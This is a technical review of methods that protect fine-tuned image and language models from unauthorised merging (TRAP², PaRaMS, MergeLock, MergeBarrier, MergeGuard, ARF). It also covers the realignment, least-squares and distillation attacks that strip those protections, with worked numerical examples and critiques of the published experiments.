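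There is less evidence on language models. Jang and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of school mathematics problems, GSM8K and ASDiv, with a weighting of $1/\sqrt{s}$ instead of $1/s$. When they interpolated linearly between a protected adapter and an ordinary one, accuracy collapsed over a broad middle range. At the midpoint, the merged model no longer attempted the problems. It repeated either the symbol that precedes a final answer or a meaningless string in mixed scripts, depending on which adapter was protected. Two ordinary adapters merged in the same way still solved the sample problems.

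This shows that TRAP² can make merging break a model that generates text. But the two adapters had learned almost the same skill. Every mixture of them also reduced the strength of both, which is the situation TRAP² trains for. Jang and colleagues list larger and more varied language models as an open question.

Some merging methods use sample data to decide how to combine the weights, and these test the scaling idea harder because they don't simply multiply each update by a number. RegMean handles one layer at a time. It feeds sample inputs $X_i$ from each task $i$ to that task's model and looks for the merged layer $W$ whose outputs come closest to those of all the original layers $W_i$:

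$$\min_{W}\;\sum_{i}\lVert W X_i - W_i X_i\rVert^2$$

Chain of Merges does the same but merges the layers in order, computing each layer's inputs with the layers it has already merged, so later layers can adapt to errors in earlier ones. With 100 sample images per task, protecting one of the ViT-B/32 adapters reduced RegMean's score from 49.1% to 9.5% and Chain of Merges' from 64.8% to 32.3%.

The result for Chain of Merges is probably the strongest evidence for TRAP² on this model. The ordinary merge beat the base model by more than 22 percentage points, so a free-rider would have wanted to use it, while the protected merge fell ten points below the base. Chain of Merges can weight each adapter separately, but it often gave the protected adapter at least as much weight as an ordinary one. Free-riders who train on sample data after merging, or use it to learn a separate coefficient for every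 parameter, get better results from protected adapters, though still much worse than from ordinary ones.

### The cost of training with TRAP²

Each TRAP² training step computes two losses instead of one, so on ViT-B/32 adapters it took 1.72 times as long as an ordinary step. Memory use hardly changed. Jang and colleagues argue that this figure overstates the extra training time, because protected adapters often need fewer steps. For each task, they set a target accuracy that both kinds of adapter could reach, and TRAP² reached it sooner on five of eight tasks. It took 5 minutes instead of 33 on the aircraft task, but 140 instead of 38 on the cars task.

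The faster cases may be partly due to a weak comparison. In this test, the ordinary aircraft adapter never exceeded 38.1% on validation images, while the one in the main experiments scored 51.7% on test images. The protected adapters scored about 52% both times. The ordinary adapter in the timing test was probably not trained well, so a developer should expect most of the 72% increase in time per step.

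Choosing $\lambda$ adds to the training time. If it is too small, the adapter still works after merging, and if it is too large, training rewards failure at other scales more than success at scale 1. For the image adapters, the values that worked were 0.01 or 0.001, and Jang and colleagues had to choose between them for each dataset. Training an adapter with both values takes about 3.4 times as long as one ordinary run with the same number of steps. For full fine-tuning, they searched over four values.

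TRAP² also restricts legitimate users who never merge anything. Many programs let users raise or lower an adapter's scale, for instance to apply an artistic style more lightly, and a protected adapter would fail at those settings. Jang and colleagues suggest that developers include a note saying that the adapter is for use on its own and may not work in merges. The note would also need to tell users to leave the scale at 1.

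## Undoing the scrambling by matching it to the base model

Before scrambling, the fine-tuned weights of a model protected with PaRaMS or MergeLock were nearly the same as those of its base model, which is public. A free-rider who downloads the protected model can therefore search for the change that brings its weights closest to the base model's, apply it, and merge the result, without having to guess the secret permutations and matrices. This realignment attack needs no data or training, so even the free-rider whom Wei, Yu and Sakuma assumed, who lacks the resources to retrain or distil a model, could carry it out.

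### Attacks by the designers of PaRaMS and MergeLock

Wei and colleagues attacked PaRaMS in the same paper that introduced it. They assumed a free-rider who understands the method and knows that the developer used it. In the feed-forward layers, this free-rider solves the defender's own assignment problem with the sign reversed. In the attention layers, the free-rider looks for the scaling factors $A'$ that bring the protected queries $Q'$ closest to those of the base model:

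$$\min_{A'}\;\lVert Q_{\text{pre}} - Q'A'\rVert^2$$

The factors for the keys are the inverses of these. (The preprint gives the transpose of $A'$ instead of its inverse. This is probably a slip, since transposing a diagonal matrix changes nothing.)

For the test, they protected a ViT-B/32 model trained on house numbers and merged it with models for six other tasks, using task arithmetic with $\lambda = 0.3$. Accuracy after merging, in per cent, was:

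| Defence | Free-rider merges directly | Free-rider realigns first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.13 | – |
| PaRaMS | 7.12 | 80.32 |
| PaRaMS with dropout | 7.01 | 64.35 |

Realignment recovered all but four points of the lost accuracy. Wei and colleagues reply that the free-rider must know the method and solve optimisation problems. Neither requirement is much of an obstacle, because the method is public and a defender solves the same assignment problems for this model in under a minute.

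Their remedy is dropout, which sets a random tenth of the weights to zero after the scrambling. This makes the match less exact and leaves gaps that realignment doesn't fill. Dropout also changes the function the model computes. Used alone, the protected model scored 96.33% on house numbers, down from 97.46%.

The gaps are easy to find, though, because fine-tuning almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero. A free-rider could realign the model and then copy the base model's weight into each gap. This would lose about a tenth of the task vector, but DARE deliberately drops a random share of a task vector before merging. A careful free-rider could therefore probably get more than 64.35%, although Wei and colleagues didn't test this.

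Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on PaRaMS in their own pairwise merges of ViT-B/32 models and found the defence even weaker. Whichever model they protected, average accuracy after realignment was within 0.3 percentage points of that of unprotected models.

Wang and colleagues also attacked their own defence, MergeLock, and recovered very little. With the scene-recognition model protected, average accuracy rose only from 3.8% to 5.4%, compared with 78.1% for unprotected merges. The largest gain was for the handwritten-digit model, from 7.1% to 22.5%. On ViT-L/14 and Flan-T5, no average rose above 11%. They concluded that a free-rider can't recover a MergeLock model without data or a lot of computing power.

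### Why a rotation can't undo MergeLock

That conclusion depends on which attack they tried. Wang and colleagues let the free-rider apply only rotations (including reflections) to the attention weights. For each head, they looked for the rotation $\Omega$ that brings the protected query and key weights closest to those of an unprotected model:

$$\min_{\Omega}\;\lVert W_Q'\,\Omega - W_Q\rVert^2 + \lVert W_K'\,\Omega - W_K\rVert^2$$

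The Kabsch algorithm computes the best rotation directly. But rotations preserve the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, and MergeLock's matrices change both. MergeLock builds each matrix as $A = RPD$. The permutation $P$ preserves lengths and angles, but the random matrix $R$ and the scaling factors in $D$ generally don't.

In the example used earlier to explain MergeLock, a rotation can't undo the scrambling, because rotations preserve lengths and angles and the matrix changed both. It turned the query (1, 2), which has a length of 2.2, into (7, 10), which has a length of 12.2. It also changed the angle between the two keys from 98°, when they were (3, 1) and (−2, 4), to 173°, now that they are (−5, 4) and (8, −5).

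MergeLock also multiplies the queries by $A$ and the keys by $A^{-\top}$. If $A$ is a rotation, these two matrices are the same and a single $\Omega$ could undo both. Otherwise they differ, so the queries and keys need different corrections.

Wang and colleagues' own measurements show that the realignment failed. It reduced the average distance between the protected query and key weights and the base model from 270.3 to 237.5, but a successful attack should have brought it close to 0.3, the distance for an ordinary fine-tuned model. The remaining distance shows only that rotations are the wrong kind of transformation for undoing this scrambling, though Wang and colleagues took it as evidence of robustness. Rotations would suit MergeBarrier much better, because Li and colleagues scramble attention with an orthogonal matrix, which is the kind of matrix the Kabsch algorithm computes.

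### How the Anchor-Guided Attack finds the secret matrix

In June 2026, *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* presented an attack that allows any matrix. Guo, Zheng and colleagues call it the Anchor-Guided Attack, with the base model as the anchor. It starts from how a secret matrix $A$ acts on the two parts of a fine-tuned weight matrix:

$$W' = (W_{\text{pre}} + \tau)A = W_{\text{pre}}A + \tau A$$

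In measurements on one fine-tuned version each of ViT-B/32, ViT-L/14, GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B, the second term was two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the first. The protected matrix is therefore almost exactly the base matrix times the secret matrix. Since the free-rider has both $W'$ and $W_{\text{pre}}$, only the secret matrix is unknown.

The attack looks for a matrix $T$ that turns the protected weights back into something close to the base weights:

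$$\min_T\;\lVert W'T - W_{\text{pre}}\rVert^2, \qquad T^{*} = (W'^{\top}W')^{-1}W'^{\top}W_{\text{pre}}$$

This is ordinary least squares, the method for fitting a straight line to data points. In ViT-B/32, the query matrix of one head is 768 by 64, so the unknown $T$ has 4,096 entries. Matching the base matrix gives 49,152 equations, or twelve for each unknown. The free-rider then uses $W'T^{*}$ in place of $W'$.

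A head with one entry per query and two input numbers is small enough to work out by hand. Its query weights are a single column. Suppose the column is (3, 4) in the base model and fine-tuning changes it to (3.1, 3.9). The defender multiplies it by a secret factor of 10 and releases (31, 39). The multiplier that brings this closest to (3, 4) is

$$T^{*} = \frac{31\times 3 + 39\times 4}{31^2 + 39^2} \approx 0.1003$$

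and the recovered column is about (3.11, 3.91). The free-rider aimed for the base weights but landed much nearer the fine-tuned ones, because no multiple of (31, 39) equals (3, 4).

Guo and colleagues fit a separate $T$ for the queries, keys, values and output weights, so the free-rider doesn't need to know which matrices the defender paired. They also apply the attack to every model before merging, protected or not, so hiding the fact that a model has a defence doesn't protect it. On unprotected ViT-B/32 models, average standalone accuracy was 88.81% both before and after the attack.

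### Putting the neurons back in order

A permutation of neurons contains only ones and zeros, and a least-squares fit would return fractions that blend neurons together. For the feed-forward layers, the attack therefore solves an assignment problem, as Wei and colleagues' attack does. It compares the incoming weights of every protected neuron $i$ with those of every base neuron $j$ by cosine similarity, which depends on direction and ignores length:

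$$\cos(i,j) = \frac{w_i'\cdot w_j^{\text{pre}}}{\lVert w_i'\rVert\,\lVert w_j^{\text{pre}}\rVert}$$

The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, and the free-rider reorders the incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights to match.

The two-neuron network from the PaRaMS section shows how this works. In the base model, the incoming weights of the two neurons are (1, 0) and (0, 1). After fine-tuning and swapping, the released file contains (0, 1) and (1.2, 0), with outgoing weights (−1, 1). The first released neuron has a similarity of 0 to the first base neuron and 1 to the second, and the second released neuron has the reverse. The total similarity is 0 in the released order and 2 if the neurons are swapped, so the algorithm swaps them. This restores the incoming weights (1.2, 0) and (0, 1) and the outgoing weights (1, −1) from before protection.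 For the input (3, 1), averaging the restored model with the base model again gives 2.3 instead of 0.

A correct assignment preserves everything the model learned, unlike the least-squares fit. Guo and colleagues prove that the assignment is correct whenever the layer's task vector is shorter than half of a margin $\delta_{\min}$, the smallest distance between the base matrix and any reordered version of itself. In the small network, the margin is 2 and the task vector's length is 0.2, well below the limit of 1.

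They say the condition also holds overwhelmingly in practice, but they don't report the margin for any real model. A rough calculation suggests that it can be fairly tight. Suppose a layer of ViT-B/32 has 3,072 neurons whose incoming weights each have length $r$ and point in unrelated directions. Half the margin is then about $r$. The layer's weights together have length about $55r$, so a task vector 1% as long has length $0.55r$. Two nearly identical neurons would be enough to break the condition. The algorithm could still find the right order, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments suggest that it usually does.

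### Recovery on image classifiers and language models

Guo and colleagues tested the attack with the same set-up as in their test of MergeGuard, with one protected model in each task-arithmetic merge. The table gives scores on the protected task, averaged over eight image tasks for the two ViT models and over three text benchmarks for Qwen2-7B. In each cell, the first number is the score of a direct merge and the second is the score after the attack:

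| Defence | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.23 | 84.58 | 49.10 |
| PaRaMS | 5.49 → 66.39 | 6.05 → 82.72 | 3.08 → 48.93 |
| PaRaMS with dropout | 5.50 → 64.98 | 5.76 → 81.99 | 3.07 → 47.79 |
| MergeLock | 5.10 → 66.39 | 4.27 → 82.72 | 2.26 → 49.01 |
| MergeBarrier | 29.32 → 60.80 | 7.00 → 80.05 | 15.80 → 47.09 |

The attack removed almost all of the protection from PaRaMS and MergeLock. On Qwen2-7B, it raised the GSM8K mathematics score of a merge with a MergeLock model from 2.12 to 66.54, compared with 66.79 for an unprotected merge. The free-rider's own tasks recovered as well. Across all eight image tasks, the average score of merges with a MergeLock model rose from 4.92% to 67.17%, compared with 67.23% without protection.

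The results were similar with two newer merging methods. LOT Merging gave the best unprotected merges of ViT-B/32, with 79.16% accuracy. MergeLock lowered this to 4.85%, and the attack raised it to 78.36%. With CAT Merging, the attack brought the accuracy of MergeLock merges back to 69.86%, compared with 70.93% for unprotected ones.

Dropout made much less difference than in Wei and colleagues' test. On house numbers, the attacked merge scored 79.00% with dropout, four points below the unprotected merge's 83.25%, while Wei and colleagues measured a gap of twenty points. This may be partly because Guo and colleagues used a milder dropout. After the attack, their models used alone averaged 88.88% with dropout and 88.80% without it, so the missing weights had no visible effect.

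MergeBarrier held up somewhat better because it replaces the second feed-forward matrix with the coefficients of a polynomial. Guo and colleagues did not try to reverse this. They restored the base model's feed-forward layers and realigned only the attention, so the free-rider lost everything the model had learned in those layers, which lowered performance by about six points on ViT-B/32 and two on Qwen2-7B. If a free-rider can calculate the original matrix from the released coefficients, as MergeBarrier's published equations suggest, they should be able to recover most of this remaining loss too.

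Combining the defences didn't help. With PaRaMS and MergeLock together, the attack raised merged accuracy on ViT-B/32 from 4.73% to 66.39%, the same as for either defence alone. Adding MergeBarrier gave a rise from 4.16% to 60.66%, about the same as for MergeBarrier alone. The algebra predicts this for attention, because the product of two invertible matrices is also invertible, and the attack solves for that product in one step.

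It is less clear how well the Qwen2-7B experiment represents MergeLock, because Qwen2 uses rotary position embeddings, which rule out a general MergeLock matrix. Guo and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this, but the attack should find a restricted matrix at least as easily as a general one, because the restricted matrix is a special case.

By early October 2026, no designer of an attacked defence appears to have published a reply. For PaRaMS, three groups have reported that realignment restores most or all of the merged accuracy. No second group appears to have repeated the attack on MergeLock or MergeBarrier, but the reason it works on MergeLock is simple enough to check by hand.

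### What the least-squares fit keeps and what it loses

Substituting the protected weights $W' = W_{\text{ft}}A$ into the formula for $T^{*}$ makes the secret disappear:

$$W'T^{*} = W_{\text{ft}}\,(W_{\text{ft}}^{\top}W_{\text{ft}})^{-1}W_{\text{ft}}^{\top}\,W_{\text{pre}} = \Pi\,W_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $W_{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuned matrix before protection, and $\Pi$ is the projection onto the column space of $W_{\text{ft}}$, the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding its columns. The attack therefore returns the base matrix with each column moved to the nearest point in that space.

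Since $A$ is no longer in the result, the defender's choice of matrix makes no difference, provided that it is invertible and rounding errors stay small, so a more random or more extreme matrix gives no extra protection. This matches the experiments, where PaRaMS and MergeLock had the same average after the attack, to two decimal places, on both ViT models, although MergeLock had moved the attention weights thirteen times as far.

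Because $W_{\text{pre}} = W_{\text{ft}} - \tau$, the recovered matrix can also be written as

$$\Pi\,W_{\text{pre}} = W_{\text{ft}} - \Pi\,\tau$$

The error is the part of the task vector that lies in the column space of the fine-tuned matrix. Its size depends on the shape of the matrix. In ViT-B/32, one head's query matrix has 64 columns of 768 numbers each, so its column space covers 64 of 768 dimensions. A randomly oriented task vector would lose 64/768, or one twelfth, of its squared length. In Qwen2-7B, where a head has 128 columns of 3,584 numbers, it would lose one twenty-eighth. Real task vectors aren't random, and the loss is larger if fine-tuning mostly adjusts directions that the head already uses.

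If the free-rider instead fits the layer's whole query matrix at once, the attack can erase everything the model learned in that matrix during fine-tuning. The matrix is 768 by 768, and if it is invertible, its column space covers every dimension. $\Pi$ then changes nothing, and the attack returns exactly the base weights. The same thing happens with a single number. If fine-tuning changes 3 to 3.1 and the defender releases 31, the multiplier that best matches the base is 3/31, which gives 3 instead of 3.1.

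Guo and colleagues' proof covers both cases without distinguishing between them. It shows that the error is never longer than the task vector, which they say explains why the attack is so effective. But a free-rider who ignored the protected attention weights and copied the base model's instead would have an error exactly as long as the task vector. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the attack does no worse, by this measure, than copying the base model's weights, which requires no fitting.

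Neither the paper nor its supplement specifies whether the fits were per head or for whole matrices. The MergeBarrier results suggest they were per head. In those merges, the free-rider had already replaced the feed-forward layers with the base model's. If the attention weights had also reverted to the base model's, the protected model would have contributed almost nothing, and accuracy on its task should have been near the 48.3% that Ilharco and colleagues measured for the base model. It was 60.80%. Skills from the other seven models might explain part of the difference on related tasks, such as house numbers and handwritten digits, but probably not all of it.

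The paper is also unclear about the output matrix. The secret multiplies this matrix from the left, giving $B^{-1}W_O$, but the attack as printed multiplies every matrix from the right. For a single head, this would require inverting a $768 \times 768$ matrix with a rank of at most 64, which is impossible. Guo and colleagues presumably transposed the output matrix first, which puts the secret on the right.

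The attacked models worked well on their own. Their average accuracy on ViT-B/32 was 88.80% for both PaRaMS and MergeLock, compared with 88.81% for the original models. For MergeBarrier it was 88.01%, and nearly all of the loss was on house numbers.

A free-rider could take the attention weights from the base model and everything else from a MergeLock model, whose feed-forward layers are unprotected. The closest available evidence on how well this crude substitution works is the reverse case, in which the free-rider kept the attention updates of a MergeBarrier model and gave up the feed-forward ones. That lost only about six points on ViT-B/32. If the attention updates matter about as much as the feed-forward ones, a MergeLock model would be nearly as useful to a free-rider who skipped the algebra as to one who used it to undo the scrambling.

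A free-rider who guesses how the defence works can do better than either method. MergeLock always scrambles the queries with a matrix and the keys with its inverse, so the free-rider can fit $T$ to the queries alone and multiply the keys by $T^{-\top}$. These changes cancel in the attention scores, so the repaired model computes exactly what the protected model computes.

Suppose a query weight of 3.1 and a key weight of 2 become 31 and 0.2 after protection, and the base query weight is 3. Multiplying the query weight by 3/31 gives 3, and multiplying the key weight by 31/3 gives about 2.07, so their product is still 6.2. Wei and colleagues' attack on PaRaMS used this paired inverse scaling, but the Anchor-Guided Attack drops it to work on any defence.

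### What realignment does to defences without a secret

Guo and colleagues also tried their attack on MergeGuard, although MergeGuard has no scrambling to undo. Accuracy on the protected task rose from 33.97% to 50.56% on ViT-B/32 and from 43.41% to 63.60% on ViT-L/14. The base models average about 48% and 65% on these tasks, so the free-rider still gained almost nothing over the base model on average.

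Recovery varied widely between tasks. On ViT-B/32, accuracy recovered almost completely on three of the eight tasks. On satellite images, for example, it rose from 39.66% to 68.50%, compared with 69.32% for an unprotected merge. But accuracy on handwritten digits reached only 49.04%, compared with 97.55% for an unprotected merge.

Guo and colleagues don't explain why the attack works at all here. One likely reason is that MergeGuard penalises large weights, which pulls them towards zero. If training shrinks all the query weights of a head by 10%, the least-squares fit can multiply them by 1/0.9 to restore their size. More generally, the fit removes every part of the task vector that lies in the column space, including uniform shrinkage. But it can't recover the changes that MergeGuard deleted.

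Nobody appears to have tried realignment on TRAP². When a developer releases only an adapter, the base weights are already in their normal places, so there may be little to match. This is less clear for a full model. In the toy network used to illustrate TRAP², the protection relied on two weights, 10 and 0.12, that compensated for each other.

A free-rider could divide the first weight by 9.13 and multiply the second by the same number. Both become about 1.095, their product is still 1.2, and at half strength the network gives 1.098 instead of 3.08. This function-preserving transformation completely removes the protection in this example. Jang and colleagues don't restrict their training to such compensating pairs, though, and a real network might rely on changes that no rescaling can undo. The experiment would take little compute and would test whether realignment can defeat a defence that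 has no secret matrix.

### Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues also propose a defence against their own attack. The attack relies on small task vectors, so their method, Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning (ARF), makes the developer train the model to have larger ones. It adds a penalty to the training loss that is supposed to push the attention weights away from the base model until they are a set distance from it. The paper prints the loss as

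$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_{\text{dist}}\sum_{\theta}\min\big(0,\;\rho\,\lVert\theta_{\text{pre}}\rVert - \lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{pre}}\rVert\big)$$

The sum covers the query, key, value and output matrices. The required distance is $\rho$ times the length of the base matrix. The experiments use $\rho = 0.05$ and $\lambda_{\text{dist}} = 1$.

As printed, the formula does the opposite of what the text describes. Suppose the base matrix has a length of 100, so the required distance is 5. At a distance of 1, the second entry in the brackets is 4, and the minimum of 0 and 4 is 0, so there is no penalty even though the weights are too close. At a distance of 8, the entry is −3, which lowers the loss, so training pushes the weights even further away. With a maximum instead of a minimum, the penalty is 4 at a distance of 1 and 0 at a distance of 8, as the text describes. The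 experiments support this reading. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights by 1% or less, so training with the printed loss would probably never reach the 5% boundary, and ARF would have had no effect.

After training, the developer scrambles the attention weights with invertible matrices, as in MergeLock. On ViT-B/32, merges with an ARF model averaged 4.63% accuracy on the protected task, and the Anchor-Guided Attack raised this only to 27.42%. On ViT-L/14, the attack raised the average from 4.53% to 29.26%. Both attacked scores are far below the base model's accuracy, so the free-rider gained nothing. Even with LOT Merging, the merging method that worked best for the free-rider, the attacked merge reached only 34.28%.

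Honest users lost little accuracy. Standalone accuracy fell from 88.81% to 88.11% on ViT-B/32 and from 94.31% to 93.69% on ViT-L/14. GPT-2, fine-tuned for text classification, lost about one point. The developer has to plan the defence before fine-tuning, whereas PaRaMS and MergeLock can be applied to a finished model.

ARF is probably the most promising of the defences that use secret matrices, but Guo and colleagues' explanation for its success, that it eliminates the difference in size between the task vector and the base weights, is incomplete. A task vector 5% the size of the base weights is still small enough that the protected matrix remains close to the base matrix times the secret. And if the fits were per head, the attack should recover the same share of a large task vector as of a small one, because the projection doesn't depend on the vector's length. For a randomly oriented update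 in ViT-B/32, that share would be eleven twelfths of the squared length.

The lost part does become larger in absolute terms. It is one twelfth of the task vector's squared length, or about 29% of its length. For a task vector 5% the size of the base weights, the error is therefore 1.4% of the base weights. That is larger than an entire ordinary task vector, so it could plausibly do serious damage.

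But the larger task vectors might also ruin merges even without a secret matrix. ARF moves the attention weights at least five times as far from the base model as ordinary fine-tuning does. Song and Zheng's survey gives a bound on the damage from averaging two models, and that bound grows 25-fold when the models are five times as far apart. Merging also shrinks the protected model's large attention changes, but its feed-forward layers have learned to work with those changes at full strength.

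Guo and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by merging ARF models without scrambling them, but they don't report this test. Their tests of other settings don't separate the explanations either. Raising $\rho$ from 0.02 to 0.08 quadrupled the required distance, yet accuracy after the attack fell only from 28.75% to 26.36%. They present this as robustness to the choice of setting. The small drop is also puzzling, because a fourfold distance should noticeably increase both the recovery error and the damage from merging.

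The answer matters to a developer considering ARF. If unscrambled ARF models merge badly, even a perfect realignment attack would be useless to a free-rider, and the developer could probably leave out the secret matrices. If they merge well, the protection lasts only until someone finds a more accurate way to undo the matrices. The paired fit for queries and keys, which loses nothing the model has learned, would be an obvious first attempt.

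## Recovering the capability by fine-tuning or distillation

Realignment to the public base model needs no data, but it recovers little from MergeGuard models, and *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* proposes ARF specifically to resist it. A free-rider with some data and a graphics card has three other options. They can merge first and repair the result by fine-tuning. They can use the original models as teachers to learn how much of each weight change to keep. Or they can distil the protected model into a fresh copy of the base model and merge that copy.

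| Procedure | Data | What the free-rider uses from the protected model | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the broken merge | Labelled examples for every task they want back | Its weights | A training run on the merged model, short or long |
| Learning merging coefficients | A few unlabelled examples for every task | Its weights and the outputs of its layers | A short training run, one layer at a time |
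| Distilling before merging | Unlabelled examples for the protected task only | Its answers | About one fine-tuning run |

### Fine-tuning the broken merge

Jang and colleagues tested the first option on TRAP², which trains an adapter to work at full strength and fail at any other. They merged eight ViT-B/32 adapters, one of them protected, and then trained the merged model on 64 labelled images from each of the eight tasks. Average accuracy reached 45.5%, against 56.9% when no adapter was protected. The base model scores 42.5% without training, so the free-rider gained three percentage points.

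Even those three points may not have come from the protected adapter. The scores are averages over all eight tasks, and the other seven adapters were ordinary. The free-rider also had 512 labelled images and could have fine-tuned the base model on them directly. Jang and colleagues don't report how that would score. If it also reached 45.5%, the merge would have contributed nothing.

A broken merge may well be a worse starting point for recovering the capability than the base model. Jang and colleagues' task-arithmetic merges with a protected adapter scored about 19 points below the base model, so a free-rider who starts from one has to regain those points before improving on the base. The only other test of this kind, GradErase on MergeGuard, also ended below the base model's accuracy.

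### Learning the merging coefficients from the original models

The second option makes better use of the protected model, because it still works perfectly well alone and can show the merged model what to do. Xu, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Scalable Model Merging with Progressive Layer-wise Distillation*, developed a method of this kind called ProDistill. They treat the fine-tuned models as teachers and the merged model as their student. Instead of one merging coefficient per model, ProDistill learns one for every single weight of every model:

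$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i}\lambda_i \odot \tau_i$$

Training starts with the first layer and works upwards. For layer $l$, the program looks for the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_i}\Big\lVert \varphi^{(l)}\big(\theta_{\text{merged}}^{(l)},\,z_x\big) - \varphi^{(l)}\big(\theta_i^{(l)},\,z_x^{(i)}\big)\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_i$ is a small set of unlabelled examples for task $i$, and $\varphi^{(l)}$ is the layer's output. The input $z_x$ comes from the merged model's own earlier layers, while $z_x^{(i)}$ comes from the teacher's. Each merged layer therefore learns to correct the errors left by the layers before it. Only one layer needs training at a time, which keeps memory use low enough for Xu and colleagues to merge language models with 13 billion parameters.

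The method works well on ordinary models. With 64 unlabelled images per task, Xu and colleagues merged eight fully fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models and got an average accuracy of 86.0%, compared with 69.2% for task arithmetic and 90.5% for the eight separate models. One image per task was enough to gain more than seven points. They also proved that for any merging method that ignores data, and any two different models, there are tasks on which both models succeed alone but the merge fails badly, even though a single model could do both. The theorem concerns the worst case, but it shows why a failed merge is weak evidence that the skills can't be combined.

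ProDistill did much worse with TRAP². Jang and colleagues gave it the same 64 images per task, and it reached 49.2% when one adapter was protected and 73.8% when none was. The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table shows the accuracy of the repaired merge over all eight tasks, in per cent, depending on which adapter had the protection:

| Protected adapter | Fine-tuning after the merge | ProDistill |
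|---|---|---|
| Cars | 34.5 | 52.1 |
| Textures | 48.4 | 70.7 |
| Satellite images | 51.4 | 33.9 |
| Traffic signs | 41.1 | 20.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| Aerial photographs | 36.5 | 42.7 |
| Aircraft | 49.3 | 64.2 |
| House numbers | 52.6 | 59.1 |
| None | 56.9 | 73.8 |

With the texture adapter protected, ProDistill's average accuracy over eight tasks came within about three points of an ordinary merge's. The loss on textures could still be substantial, because a 25-point drop on that task alone would lower the average by about three points. With the traffic-sign adapter protected, average accuracy was less than half the base model's. Losing one task completely would have left the average at around 65%, so no single lost task could explain the drop.

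### What a larger budget might change

TRAP² does not make this kind of recovery impossible. ProDistill uses a separate coefficient for every weight, so a free-rider can set any weight that fine-tuning changed to any value. If a weight is 1 in the base model and 1.2 in the fine-tuned one, a coefficient of 0.5 gives 1.1 and a coefficient of −5 gives 0. ProDistill is therefore closer to training the whole model than to choosing how to mix models.

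In the toy network used earlier to explain TRAP², the protected update added 9 to the first weight and subtracted 0.88 from the second. Multiplying the first change by 0.022 and the second by 0 gives weights of 1.2 and 1. The product is still the required 1.2, but the two large changes that compensated for each other are gone, and the result merges like an ordinary model.

Finding such coefficients is harder than writing them down. If training adjusts a coefficient $\lambda$ by plain gradient descent, the chain rule gives a change in the weight itself of

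$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\tau^2\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The weights that fine-tuning changed most therefore move fastest. With ordinary models this is probably helpful, since large changes tend to mark the weights that matter for the task. In the toy network, though, the first weight would move about a hundred times as far as the second for the same gradient, because $(9/0.88)^2 \approx 105$. Training would overshoot easily. This might explain why ProDistill did worse than plain fine-tuning when the satellite-image or traffic-sign adapter was protected, but nobody appears to have checked.

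The free-rider in the test also had little data, with only 64 of the satellite dataset's 27,000 images. The car dataset has 196 classes, so 64 labelled images leave at least two thirds of them with no examples. Jang and colleagues don't say how many training steps they used. For ordinary models, Xu and colleagues found that accuracy nearly reached its final level after about ten passes through the data, and that going from 64 to 256 images per task added only two points. But those merges started at about 70% and had little left to gain. A protected merge starts much lower, so more data or more steps could help much more.

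ProDistill may also have underperformed in this test. Even without protection, it fell 14 points short of the separate models, compared with only four or five points in Xu and colleagues' own experiments. One set of experiments used adapters and the other full models, which may explain part of the difference. A free-rider who tunes the method more carefully might also get better results from protected adapters.

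With enough labelled data and training, the repaired merge should eventually match a model fine-tuned from the base. By then, however, the free-rider has done the fine-tuning themselves, and the protected weights have saved them nothing. A larger test would need to measure how much less data or compute a free-rider needs with the protected adapter than without it. The 64-image experiments don't answer that, since they use only one budget and include no run from the base model.

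### Distilling first and merging afterwards

Both of these procedures put the protected weights into the merge and then try to repair the damage. Distillation avoids the damage by leaving those weights out. Wei and colleagues tried it on PaRaMS and called it the "ultimate adaptive attack". The free-rider proceeds as follows:

1. They collect unlabelled examples of the kind the protected model was trained on.
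2. They run the protected model alone on these examples and record its answers.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the examples, using the recorded answers as labels.
4. They merge this new model, which has never been scrambled, with their own.

Wei and colleagues tested distillation on the house-number model with both PaRaMS and dropout. Realignment had recovered only 64.4% accuracy on this model, but distillation gave 82.3% after merging, compared with 84.1% for a merge without any defence. Part of the remaining gap may come from the dropout, which had slightly weakened the teacher model.

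This appears to be the only published experiment that distils a protected model before merging it. It covers one small image model and one easy task with ten possible answers. Wei and colleagues still expect the attack to defeat every defence that keeps the standalone model working, and there is a simple argument that they are right.

### Why preserved outputs leave a usable teacher

PaRaMS and MergeLock satisfy the condition that the protected weights $\eta(\theta_{\text{def}})$ give the same output as the original weights for every input. Suppose a free-rider runs the protected model on the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and records the results. Then

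$$\big\{(x_j,\; f(x_j,\eta(\theta_{\text{def}})))\big\}_{j=1}^{n} \;=\; \big\{(x_j,\; f(x_j,\theta_{\text{def}}))\big\}_{j=1}^{n}$$

The protected model produces exactly the training set that the unprotected model would have, so a student trained on it will be just as good, and merge just as well, as a student of the unprotected model. The defence therefore can't make distillation fail or require more compute. It can only prevent direct merging, which takes less compute than distillation.

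The argument doesn't guarantee that distillation succeeds. A student model learns only the behaviour that the examples draw out of the teacher. Photographs of house numbers cover nearly everything that a house-number classifier does, but a set of mathematics questions may cover only a small part of what a language model learned in fine-tuning. That limit would apply equally to an unprotected teacher, so it isn't an effect of the defence.

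Defences that change the outputs slightly are in a similar position. According to *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, MergeGuard "minimally affects the standalone model", so the model remains a good teacher. The same is true of ARF and TRAP², whose image models are about as accurate alone as ordinary ones. A student of a TRAP² adapter would be trained only on the adapter's outputs at full strength, so nothing in its training would make it develop the same sensitivity to scaling.

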